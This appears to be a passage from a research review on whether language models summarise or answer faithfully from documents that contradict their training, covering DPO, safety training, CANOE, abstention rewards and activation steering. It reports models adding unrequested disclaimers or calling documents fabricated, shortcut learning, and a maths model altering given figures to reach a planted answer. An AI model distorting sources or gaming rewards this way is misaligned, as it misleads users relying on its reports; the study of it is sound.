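DPO's effect on Tulu-3 depends heavily on the task. In the support task, both SFT versions already had gaps of around 30 points, and DPO added little. In the question task, the 8B model's gap shrank slightly after DPO. So DPO can't have created the whole tendency in Tulu-3, though it did produce the tendency in summaries. The simpler account, that DPO creates the tendency, fits OLMo-3 better, since DPO widened that model's gap in every task except extraction.

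Zahraei and colleagues also checked the stages of OLMo-3 7B without generating new summaries at each one. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final model and gave each summary *y* of a document *x* a score at every earlier stage:

score = [log *P*(*y* given *x*) − log *P*(*y*)] / length of *y*

The score measures how much the document raises the summary's probability. For misinformation and stereotypes, the rate at which faithful summaries outscored unfaithful ones dipped sharply at DPO and ended lower than in the base model, though it never fell below half. For the other documents, the rate ended higher than in the base model.

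### What the gap says about cues

Both documents in a pair come with the same request and prompt format, so a model should report them equally faithfully whether it has a general disposition to ground its answers in sources or only a habit triggered by cues in the prompt. The gap shows that faithfulness also depends on how a claim compares with what training taught the model to accept or avoid. The model could still have a real tendency to ground its answers that another tendency sometimes overrides.

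Small changes in wording mostly had little effect on the gap. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the ordinary summary prompt changed the gap by less than 5 points for every model. That line doesn't mention documents, though, so there was little reason to expect a large effect.

DPO had more effect when the prompt asked the model to think step by step first. After DPO, Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 26.1 points with that instruction and 17.4 without it. The SFT version's gap without the instruction was 17.6, so DPO didn't widen the gap in that case.

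Asking for step-by-step thinking widened the gap in 17 of the 22 versions. Llama-3.1-70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's hardly changed, but only because its summaries of agreeing documents also became less faithful. Of its summaries, 42.4% passed for agreeing documents and 10.3% for opposing ones. Many of its replies described the document as fabricated, satirical or hypothetical. Those weren't the summaries the user asked for, but the documents were fabricated, and at least one reply was correct that its document gave no specific data.

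An explicit instruction had larger effects. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 of the versions to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. On opposing documents, GPT-4o's faithfulness rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%, and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%. The median improvement was 8.8 points.

A request to summarise a document already calls for a report of what it says, so the instruction mainly makes the same task more explicit. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 evidently depended largely on that reminder to report false claims faithfully. They seem to rely on a cue more than on a robust disposition, although a reader could take "summarise" to leave more room for a warning. The question and support tasks also told the models to use only the document, and several still had gaps of over 30 points.

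Zahraei and colleagues report that the instruction made five of the fifteen versions worse, but one of these was unchanged and another lost only 0.3 points. Of the other three, Llama-3.1 8B lost 2.1 points, Tulu-3 8B lost 5.2, and Gemma-3 12B lost 6.6. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a stereotype accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned disclaimers, but Gemma became less faithful instead of giving the same reports without them. Its faithfulness rate on claims about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

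### How much comes from safety training

Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of the gap to training that teaches models to avoid harmful content. To test this, they repeated Tulu-3's SFT and DPO stages on Llama-3.1-8B, with and without safety data. A classifier removed examples in which the assistant refused, gave warnings or otherwise tried to avoid harm. They then repeated other examples to keep the dataset the same size. The gaps, in points, were:

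| Stage and documents | All data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all documents | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| SFT, misinformation and stereotypes | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| SFT, facts and maths | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| DPO, all documents | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| DPO, misinformation and stereotypes | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| DPO, facts and maths | 20.8 | 25.0 |

The filter removed a lot of safety training, since the DPO model's average on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. But most of the gap remained, and the overall reduction of 1.6 points is small enough to be sampling error. That figure combines an improvement on misinformation and stereotypes with a worse result on facts and maths. Even on misinformation and stereotypes, the gap shrank by only a fifth. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of the gap on those two topics, but from these figures it looks more like a contributor.

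A general preference for true statements could explain much of the rest. Zahraei and colleagues gave pairs of faithful and unfaithful replies to Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers during training. It scored the faithful reply higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% of those on misinformation and stereotypes, but in only 23.1% of those on simple false facts, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, which has nothing to do with safety. The preference for truth isn't consistent, though, since the reward model usually scored the faithful reply higher when the document contained false maths.

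Those replies came from fixed templates. When models wrote the replies, the reward model showed no significant preference either way on misinformation and stereotypes. So the measurement doesn't establish what the training signal rewards in practice.

Changing the preference pairs had a larger effect than removing safety data. Zahraei and colleagues ran DPO on the released SFT version of Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 new pairs in which the better reply was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model's gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO version.

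They describe this as halving the gap, which is true relative to standard DPO, but the SFT model they started from had a gap of only 6.3 points with the same prompt. That model summarised 88.4% of the opposing documents faithfully, compared with 74.1% after standard DPO and 86.7% after DPO on the new pairs. The new pairs therefore avoided most of the drop seen with standard DPO, but they didn't make the model more faithful to opposing documents than it was before DPO.

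The new run also left out the ordinary preference data, and that omission may explain part of the benefit. A third run, with an equally small number of ordinary pairs, would help separate this effect from that of the new data. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test the new model's safety or general abilities, so either may have declined. Methods designed to make models more faithful need the same checks.

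### An "override direction"

Zahraei and colleagues also looked for the tendency in Gemma-3 27B's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. For 82 pairs on misinformation and stereotypes, they subtracted the activations for the agreeing document from those for the opposing one. At layer 30, one direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences.

They then removed that component while the model summarised 30 hand-picked opposing documents, all about misinformation and stereotypes. Under keyword-based scoring, the number of faithful summaries rose from 18 to 28. Of the 12 unfaithful summaries, 11 became faithful, but one faithful summary became unfaithful. When the judge model scored a different-sized subset, only 4 of 6 unfaithful summaries improved.

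In a separate test on 100 documents, adjusting the activations along a similar direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. The effect collapsed when the adjustment was twice as strong as the best setting.

Zahraei and colleagues call this an override direction rather than a faithfulness direction. In several languages, words such as "according" lie at one end and words such as "despite" and "unfortunately" at the other, so the direction seems to separate reporting a source from distancing oneself from it. The experiments show that intervening inside one model can change the behaviour without retraining, but they covered only a narrow set of documents.

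### Real posts

The FaithConflict documents use an authoritative style so that a model can't dismiss them as obviously unreliable. To see whether the problem also occurs with ordinary writing, Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the plain prompt, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 replies, and hedging was the main failure. Asking for step-by-step thinking made all seven models more faithful, whereas it had widened the gap for most models on the FaithConflict documents.

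These posts have no true counterparts, so the failure rates on false and true posts can't be compared. The reported rates look more like an upper bound on how often disagreement with the source causes unfaithfulness, because some of the same failures would probably occur with true posts. Zahraei and colleagues treat them as a lower bound. For example, the judge's rules count "the author claims" as hedging, but it is also a natural way to summarise a stranger's post about their health. Pairing each post with a version that makes a true claim in the same style would show how much of the hedging depends on the misinformation.

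## Training models to be faithful, and how far it transfers

Zahraei and colleagues prevented most of the harm that standard DPO did to summaries by rebuilding the preference pairs, but they both trained and tested on summaries. Other researchers have developed training methods specifically to make models faithful, and several report large gains on datasets and tasks that the training didn't include. A gain on new facts or a new dataset doesn't distinguish between the two explanations if the test kept the instruction and layout from training, because a model that had learned to be faithful only when cued would improve as easily as one that had learned to be faithful in general.

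### Fine-tuning on altered passages

The oldest method is supervised fine-tuning on altered passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to their training data. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2023), Daliang Li and colleagues also added irrelevant passages. Under their scheme, the target answer to the question about France's capital would be London after the London passage. After the passage about Lyon's silk, the target would be the model's answer without a passage, which is Paris.

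The model thus learns to follow a relevant passage even when it is false, and to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant. Many later methods instead train models to answer "I don't know" after the Lyon passage. Training on only one of these responses doesn't teach a model when to give the other.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with plain fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on 10,000 synthetic questions with passages, half of which contained a false answer. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.3% on ConFiQA, whose false passages resemble the training data, and from 45.2% to 65.7% on CNQ, whose passages contain swapped answers in the style of Longpre and colleagues.

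But accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.0% on *FaithEval*'s counterfactual questions, and from an average of 44.8% to 21.0% on four sets of questions with retrieved passages. What the model learned worked for passages like those in training, but not for documents in general.

### Preference pairs

Context-DPO, which Baolong Bi and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. Take the ConFiQA passage that gives Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. The preferred answer would be Catalan and the rejected one Spanish. DPO then reduces

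loss = −log σ(*β* [Δ(Catalan) − Δ(Spanish)])

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, *β* is a fixed positive number, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). At the start both changes are 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as Catalan gains on Spanish.

The formula doesn't explain why results in Catalan improve. The loss would fall if the model read the passage more carefully, but also if it copied names from passages more readily or avoided familiar answers.

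When Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with Context-DPO, its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 72.9% on ConFiQA, which Bi and colleagues built along with Context-DPO, and from 45.2% to 62.3% on CNQ. On *FaithEval* its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 37.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell similarly, from 56.1% to 45.7%. *FaithEval* also presents false passages, so a model that had learned to follow documents over its own knowledge should have improved. It differs from the other two benchmarks mainly in using multiple-choice questions about school science. Training on short written answers may have made the models worse at choosing an option, which would explain some of the fall, but a dependence on format would also be evidence against a general disposition to follow sources.

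Training on longer outputs also transferred unevenly. Si and colleagues trained models on news summaries with SCOPE, a preference method. Qwen2.5-7B's summaries became more faithful, but its ConFiQA accuracy fell from 61.0% to 47.9%. Llama-3-8B improved on both measures.

### Rewards that a program can check

Si and colleagues' own method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning. They began with about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). For each fact they used, GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question whose correct answer was the object, so the trained model's answers were easy to check without human labels.

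Of the 10,000 training questions, 2,000 had passages that stated the answer plainly, 2,000 required the model to link two to four facts, and 1,000 came with a mix of passages for different questions. The other 5,000 were counterfactual versions of these three types, in which GPT-4o supplied a similar but false object.

The model had to write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It could earn one point for each of the following:

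- **Accuracy:** the short answer exactly matches the correct one.
- **Proxy:** the model still gives the correct short answer when its own long answer replaces the passage.
- **Format:** the reply has all three parts, correctly marked.

Suppose a counterfactual passage states that Super Mario comes from South Korea. Here is how some replies would probably score:

| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy | Format | Total |
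|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario originated in South Korea. | South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Super Mario originated in South Korea. | Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Super Mario originated in Japan. | Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The passage gives no country. | Unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model writes seven replies to each prompt. If three score 3 and four score 1, the average is about 1.9, so the update makes the replies that scored 3 more likely and those that scored 1 less likely.

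The proxy reward doesn't really measure whether the long answer is faithful. A long answer that named South Korea and then invented a release date would still earn all three points, because the model could find the country in it.

It does prevent a different failure. When Si and colleagues rewarded only a single short answer, the model started answering everything in fragments. Its summary of an article about a struggling comedy club was "Comedy clubs". On tasks that called for long answers, it scored 23.5 for quality, compared with 79.7 for the full method. Si and colleagues gave no faithfulness score for this version because such fragments would have inflated it.

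They describe the fragments as text copied from the source, which fits most of their examples. But when the model simplified a passage about the first Pokémon games, it wrote "Pocket Monsters Red and Green", though "Pocket Monsters" doesn't appear in the passage.

### CANOE on eleven tests

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first eight rows show the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer or chose the correct option. The last three show the percentage of replies in which a checking model found no unsupported statement.

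| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (false passages) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| FiQA (true versions of ConFiQA) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
| CNQ (swapped answers) | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| *FaithEval* (false science) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| HotpotQA (retrieved passages) | 18.2 | 5.4 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| Natural Questions (retrieved) | 40.3 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 46.9 |
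| TriviaQA (retrieved) | 60.2 | 26.3 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| WebQSP (retrieved) | 60.4 | 33.6 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| XSum (summaries) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| WikiLarge (simplification) | 77.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

CANOE improved every score, and its average was higher than GPT-4o's. The headline gain of 22.6 points somewhat exaggerates the improvement because it relies on exact matches. On FiQA, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, but the untrained model had often given the right answer in too many words to match exactly. The average gain is 16.2 points when longer replies that contain the answer also count.

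The tests differ from the training by varying amounts. ConFiQA and FiQA use the same 41 Wikidata relations as the training data, so they differ from it mostly in the particular facts. CNQ and the retrieved passages come from new datasets, *FaithEval* adds a new answer format, and summarising and simplifying are new tasks. The method also carried over to Chinese, where the score for faithful summaries of meetings rose from 42.2 to 65.2. Longer output was a smaller change than it appears, because the model had to write a long answer throughout training.

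Si and colleagues tested CANOE with its training prompt, an instruction to work from the passage and reason before answering. They gave the other models simpler prompts, such as a request to answer in a few words. They report no result for the untrained model with CANOE's prompt, so the prompt alone may account for some of the gain.

Training on false passages accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual training questions with factual ones, the average exact-match score on the question-answering tests fell from 67.7% to 62.6%, still far above the untrained model's 36.3%.

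A larger gap is that every passage in CANOE's training contained an answer, so training never rewarded the model for recognising that one was missing. The tests don't measure this ability. *FaithEval* includes unanswerable questions, but Si and colleagues used only the counterfactual part. For the retrieved passages, which sometimes lack the answer, they counted only correct answers, so a correct guess from memory scored better than "I don't know".

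An example from Si and colleagues shows how CANOE training changed the model's answers. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B replied that the passages didn't specify. The CANOE version found a character in an American sitcom who shouts "Opa!" after breaking plates, and inferred that Greeks might say the same. Si and colleagues mark the second reply correct and the first wrong. The second could count as faithful because its inference is openly tentative, but the first isn't clearly a mistake.

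### How many questions should have an answer

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when training includes only questions that the passage answers. They trained three models with GRPO on pairs of full and edited passages, using these rewards:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Edited | −1 | −1 | +1 |

They then varied the share of training examples that had full passages. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four parts of their benchmark:

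| Full passages in training | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The rewards explain most of this pattern. Let *α* be the share of full passages, and *a* the model's accuracy when it answers from one. The average rewards for three simple policies are:

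- Answer only when the passage is sufficient: *αa* + (1 − *α*)
- Always answer: *αa* − (1 − *α*)
- Always abstain: (1 − *α*) − *α*

If every passage is full, the first two policies earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by checking the passage. At 65% accuracy, about what Llama had before training, checking earns 0.41 more reward than the better of the other two policies when a quarter of the passages are full, 0.83 more when half are, and 0.50 more when three quarters are. The advantage is largest near an even mix, where strict accuracy also peaked.

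CANOE's training resembles that in the last row of the table. The prompts and models differ, so CANOE may not over-answer nearly every time, but its good results on eleven tests don't rule out a strong tendency to over-answer.

The last row also gives a rough idea of *K*, the share of answers that a model knows without the passage. After training on full passages alone, Llama answered almost every question, and it gave the benchmark's answer to 52.8% of the edited multi-passage ones. Some of these answers will be lucky guesses or inferences from the remaining text, but the figure suggests that the model didn't need the missing passage for many of these questions.

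Zhang and colleagues tried a second reward that penalised a wrong answer on a full passage as heavily as an abstention. They report the same overall trend, but the method became more fragile. When 25% of the passages were full, Llama's strict accuracy on true ConFiQA passages was 1.4%, compared with 67.0% under the first reward.

### Learning the dataset instead of the task

Even a balanced mix can teach the wrong rule if the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different places. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. Their training data came from two sources: multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, and single-hop questions, which need only one. They trained each model in three ways:

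- with full passages for multi-hop questions and edited passages for single-hop questions
- with full passages for single-hop questions and edited passages for multi-hop questions
- with both versions of the passage for every question, drawn from both sources

In the first two versions, the dataset always predicts whether the model should answer, just as the marker *M* always agreed with the task *T* in the imagined training set. A model could therefore do well by recognising the dataset, without checking the evidence.

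The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave an answer, right or wrong. Ideally it would answer every question when given a full passage and none when given an edited one.

| Test passages | Before training | Full multi-hop, edited single-hop | Full single-hop, edited multi-hop | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, full | 93.5% | 97.4% | 4.4% | 89.4% |
| Multi-hop, edited | 56.6% | 63.4% | 3.3% | 18.1% |
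| Single-hop, full | 94.0% | 38.3% | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| Single-hop, edited | 45.4% | 1.4% | 83.2% | 13.7% |
| True ConFiQA, full | 96.2% | 72.3% | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| True ConFiQA, edited | 45.9% | 5.9% | 83.2% | 11.0% |
| False ConFiQA, full | 81.5% | 46.1% | 96.2% | 80.8% |
| False ConFiQA, edited | 47.0% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 12.3% |

After the first kind of training, Llama over-answered 63.4% of multi-hop questions and wrongly declined 61.7% of single-hop ones. With the sources swapped, it instead wrongly declined 95.6% of multi-hop questions and over-answered 83.2% of single-hop ones. Both kinds of training used the same model, reward and general aim, so the difference must come from which dataset supplied which kind of passage.

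Llama made some use of the evidence. After the first kind of training, it answered 38.3% of single-hop questions when given a full passage but only 1.4% when given an edited one, so it had learned a mixture of the intended rule and the shortcut.

The ConFiQA rows suggest that transfer to a new dataset isn't reliable evidence of real understanding, because a shortcut can transfer too. The training data contained no ConFiQA questions, yet after the second kind of training, Llama answered edited ConFiQA passages almost exactly as often as edited single-hop ones. ConFiQA passages tend to be short descriptions of one subject, like the single-hop passages, while the multi-hop set uses collections of articles. The shortcut was probably tied to a visible feature, such as length or the number of passages, and carried over to ConFiQA because its passages share that feature.

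Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B showed clear signs of the same shortcut, but Qwen3-4B mostly did not. When the answerable training questions were single-hop, Qwen3-4B wrongly declined only 9.6% of multi-hop questions, and its strict accuracy improved on both sources. Zhang and colleagues conclude, with suitable caution, that mismatched data may induce shortcuts.

### What matched pairs carried over

Training on matched pairs removes this shortcut. Each question appears once with an answer and once without, so a rule based on the dataset would be wrong half the time. Strict accuracy rose for all four models on all four parts of the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-hop questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-hop ones.

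It also rose on the two ConFiQA sets, which Zhang and colleagues used only for testing. Llama's score went from 45.1% to 76.0% with true passages and from 19.1% to 42.4% with false ones. The score with false passages stayed fairly low mainly because the model often gave an answer other than the planted one. It answered 80.8% of the questions with full false passages but gave the planted answer to only 47.0%. Learning when to answer evidently helped the model follow false passages only to a limited extent.

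General ability mostly held up, as Zhang and colleagues report, although Qwen3-4B lost about 4 points on a broad test of knowledge, MMLU-Pro.

The new test sets still resembled the training data. Qwen3-32B had rewritten the single-hop training passages to remove their answers, and it rewrote the ConFiQA test passages in the same way. A model could learn to decline to answer when a passage shows traces of that editing, such as an abrupt join where a sentence used to be. This could be tested with passages that Qwen3-32B had edited without removing the answer. If the model still answered, traces of editing would be unlikely to explain why it declined on the others.

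Training and testing probably also shared a prompt, which tells the model to decline if the evidence is missing. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate training prompt, and they report no results with different wording. If the prompt was the same, the experiment changed the questions, the datasets and the truth of the passages but not the cue. The results are good evidence that training on matched pairs teaches a model to check for evidence when told to, but they don't show what the model would do for a user who never mentions the option of declining.

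### Asking the model about its own answer

CANOE and the matched pairs both need a correct answer for every training question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried to reduce this requirement. After the model replies, it receives a second prompt with a general yes-or-no question about the reply. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "yes", so a probability of 0.9 earns −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 earns −2.30. One question is whether the context supports the answer, regardless of whether the answer seems right. Another is whether the solution uses only information from the context.

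They trained the base model Qwen3-4B on 1,600 questions from eight reading datasets and tested it on 300 counterfactual questions from *FaithEval*, which supplied none of the training data. Before this training, the model scored 28.2%. Training with an exact-match reward alone raised the score to 61.8%, and adding the yes-or-no questions raised it to 70.4%.

So most of the gain came from ordinary rewards for correct answers, on datasets that weren't designed to contradict the model. Part of that gain was probably the model learning to put answers in the required format, since a base model has had no training as an assistant. The extra 8.6 points from the yes-or-no questions are less certain. Their margin of error is about 7.5 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

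This experiment used labels twice, although Rentschler and Roberts present the improvement as faithfulness without labels. The exact-match reward requires the correct answer, and so does a third yes-or-no question about whether the reply matches that answer.

Training and testing also used the same cue, a prompt that told the model to answer solely from the context, "even if it appears incorrect or implausible". That wording nearly describes *FaithEval*. The model's faithfulness did transfer from ordinary passages to false ones, but the model had been trained to obey an instruction that already covered false ones.

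Adding the yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy on DROP, where many answers require arithmetic. Accuracy was 50.7% with the exact-match reward alone and 24.2% with the questions added, which is below the untrained model's 33.3%. This may be because the model, when judging its own replies, treated calculated numbers as unsupported because the passages didn't contain them.

In a separate experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the model school maths problems with the correct answer in brackets. At test time they replaced that answer with a random wrong one. In one problem, a program had 60 downloads in its first month, 180 in its second and 126 in its third, but the prompt gave the total as 540. A model trained for correct answers worked out the true total of 366, then changed the third month to 300 downloads to reach 540. During training, copying the number and doing the sum gave the same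 answer. With a yes-or-no question about whether the solution followed logically from the problem, the model usually ignored the false number and got more than 80% of the problems right.

### Correct answers with unsupported steps

Rewarding the final answer can have a similar effect when a model reasons about documents. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) checked each step of a model's written reasoning against the passages. A step counted as faithful if the passages supported every claim in it, or if it followed logically from them. Human annotators labelled 437 pieces of reasoning that were difficult to judge. Of those with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

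Pham, Le and Luu then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. One version earned a reward only for how closely its final answer matched the correct one. Another earned an additional reward from a separate model that scored the steps. The table shows the average faithfulness of the steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B:

| Model size | Before training | Answers rewarded | Answers and steps rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
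| 1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answers raised the smallest model's answer score on questions that need several passages from 17.7 to 39.1, but made its steps less faithful. The 8B model's steps also became slightly less faithful, but the 4B model's did not. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, agreed on the direction of change at each size.

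The benefit of rewarding the steps is harder to interpret, because the gains may partly come from the trained models learning to satisfy the particular judges that evaluated them. The model that scored the steps was trained on labels that three other models agreed on. One of the three was Qwen3.5-27B, the judge used for the table, and another came from the same Gemma family as the second judge. This overlap can't explain the smallest model's loss of faithfulness under answer-only rewards, because that training used neither the judges nor their labels.

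## What happens inside the model

A model's replies don't show how it chose between a passage and its own knowledge, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it answers, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. Zahraei and colleagues found their "override direction" this way. Others have used this method to look for what determines whether a model answers London or Paris when the passage gives one and its weights store the other.

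### Patching and steering

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers. For each token it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

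Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the prompt contains "The capital of France is London" and asks for the capital of France. The model answers London when the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and Paris when it is "Ignore the context". Researchers repeat the London run, but replace one layer's output with the same layer's output from the Paris run. If the answer changes to Paris, that layer's output carries information that affects the choice.

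In steering, which needs no second run, researchers find a direction (a fixed pattern of changes to the 4,096 numbers) and add or subtract some of it while the model is answering. This can show that a direction is able to control the answer, but a model might respond to a large artificial push along a direction it hardly uses otherwise.

### A task with two right answers

Minder and colleagues designed their training task, in which an instruction determines whether the model should answer London or Paris, partly to look for the mechanism inside the model that switches between the two. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, changing only its attention components. The examples used invented passages, such as one in which a Finnish-born artist named Pasi Rautiainen becomes an honorary citizen of Tunisia.

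Their measure counts a passage and question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions:

pair accuracy = pairs answered correctly under both instructions / all pairs

A model that always followed the passage would score 0, and so would one that always ignored it.

The instruction came in two formats. The verbal format used sentences like those above, and the numerical format used "Context weight: 1" for the passage and "Context weight: 0" for memory. A model trained on the numerical format also did well with the verbal one, but a model trained on the verbal format struggled with the numerical one. This weakness was greater in Mistral-7B and smaller in Gemma-2 9B.

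This test changes the marker while keeping the meaning nearly the same, and the failure on numbers looks like a habit tied to the cue. But "Context weight: 0" is obscure enough that a person might not understand it either. The success in the other direction is weak evidence for a disposition, because the instruct model had already been trained to follow verbal requests. A paraphrase in everyday words would have been a fairer test.

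### Finding the layers

To find where the model takes in the instruction, Minder and colleagues patched in attention outputs from another run at the last token of the prompt. Testing every combination of 32 layers would take over four billion tests, so they used a search in which the number of tests grows with the number of layers rather than the number of combinations. The search patches more and more layers, starting from the first, until the other run's answer becomes likely somewhere in the model. It then drops early layers that make no difference and adds any later layers needed to stop the model from suppressing the new answer.

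Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Those layers might have encoded the answer itself, so Minder and colleagues also decoded the model's answer at each layer. The passage's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that layers 12 to 16 encode which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

In further tests, Minder and colleagues kept the instruction the same and patched between prompts with different answers. Patching layers 15 to 21 and layer 24 was enough to change a remembered answer, such as Paris to Rome. For an answer from the passage, patching layers 15 to 25 and layer 30 worked, but so did patching layers 24 to 31 alone. The search therefore finds one sufficient set of layers, and other sets may also work. They suggest that layer 24 loads either the remembered answer or the one from the passage, depending on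 what the earlier layers have written.

Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar order in other model families. When they decoded each layer's preference between the true and false capitals, the two separated clearly only in the second half of the model.

### One number at layer 16

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that encodes the choice. They took pairs of runs that differed only in the instruction, swapped the part of the residual stream along a candidate direction, and adjusted the direction until the swap reversed the answer as reliably as possible.

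If *h* is the residual stream at the last token and *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then *u*·*h* is the amount of that direction present. They can set this amount to any chosen value *c*:

new *h* = *h* + (*c* − *u*·*h*) *u*

The researchers set the component along *u* to *c* = 6 when they wanted the model to answer from the passage, and to *c* = −6 when they wanted it to answer from memory. For example, if the component is 2 and they want the model to answer Paris, which is the answer from memory, they subtract 8*u*. This doesn't change the components orthogonal to *u*.

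They steered the models on prompts without the verbal or numerical instruction. These are the pair accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the model | Verbal instruction | Numerical instruction | Steered, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned on the task | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| Instruct, ten examples in the prompt | 92% | 56% | 83% |
| Instruct, neither | 45% | 6% | 73% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the task | 83% | 88% | 20% |
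| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 25% | 31% | 88% |
| Base, neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each format has its own fine-tuned models, and the last column is for those trained on the verbal format. The steered base model fine-tuned on the numerical format scored 37%.

In the fine-tuned instruct model, setting one number recovered most of the effect of the instruction. The result for the ordinary instruct model is more informative because it had no training on the task. It scored 45% with the verbal instruction and 73% with steering, so it could evidently draw on either source for many questions where the instruction alone failed to make it do so.

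For the steering prompts, Minder and colleagues removed the line about which source to use but kept the "Context:" label and an opening request to answer "considering the provided context". Because these cues remained, the result doesn't show how the switch behaves in a prompt like the one about the niece's map.

They repeated the procedure on two other models. Steering raised the score of Mistral's ordinary instruct version from 11% to 72%, and of Gemma's from 44% to 60%. In the fine-tuned Gemma, where they had found the direction, steering scored 48%, compared with 84% for the verbal instruction.

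### A mechanism that was already there

The same direction works in models that were never fine-tuned on the task, so fine-tuning probably didn't create the switch from nothing. The base model given ten examples is the strongest evidence, since it had no post-training. Pretraining seems to have produced a switch that can favour either source, and later training and prompts can set it.

Unedited models also appear to use this direction. Minder and colleagues measured how much of it was present under each of the two instructions, across twelve combinations of model version, training and format. Pair accuracy was higher when the two amounts were further apart, with a correlation of 0.91 for Llama, 0.87 for Mistral and 0.98 for Gemma.

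If post-training mostly adjusts an existing mechanism, different developers could easily push it in different directions. Fouilhé and colleagues found such differences when they compared base models with their post-trained versions on six kinds of fact. Post-training lowered the use of memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct. It lowered memory use by 5 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, which starts from the same base models as Ministral-3 Instruct.

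The fine-tuned base model fits this account less well. It learned the task well, but steering it along the shared direction hardly worked. Minder and colleagues suggest that this is because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction. It may use a similar switch along a different direction, or it may have learned another way to do the task.

A switch of this kind is further evidence against pure copying. It doesn't settle whether the model has a disposition or a habit, since either the meaning of the task or a familiar phrase could set the switch.

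### What sets the switch when there is no instruction

Most prompts don't tell the model which source to trust. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether models in such cases are more likely to follow a passage that sounds authoritative. They gave open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters two versions of the same false claim, one stating that the grass is "definitely purple" and the other calling this an "unverified rumor". Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14%.

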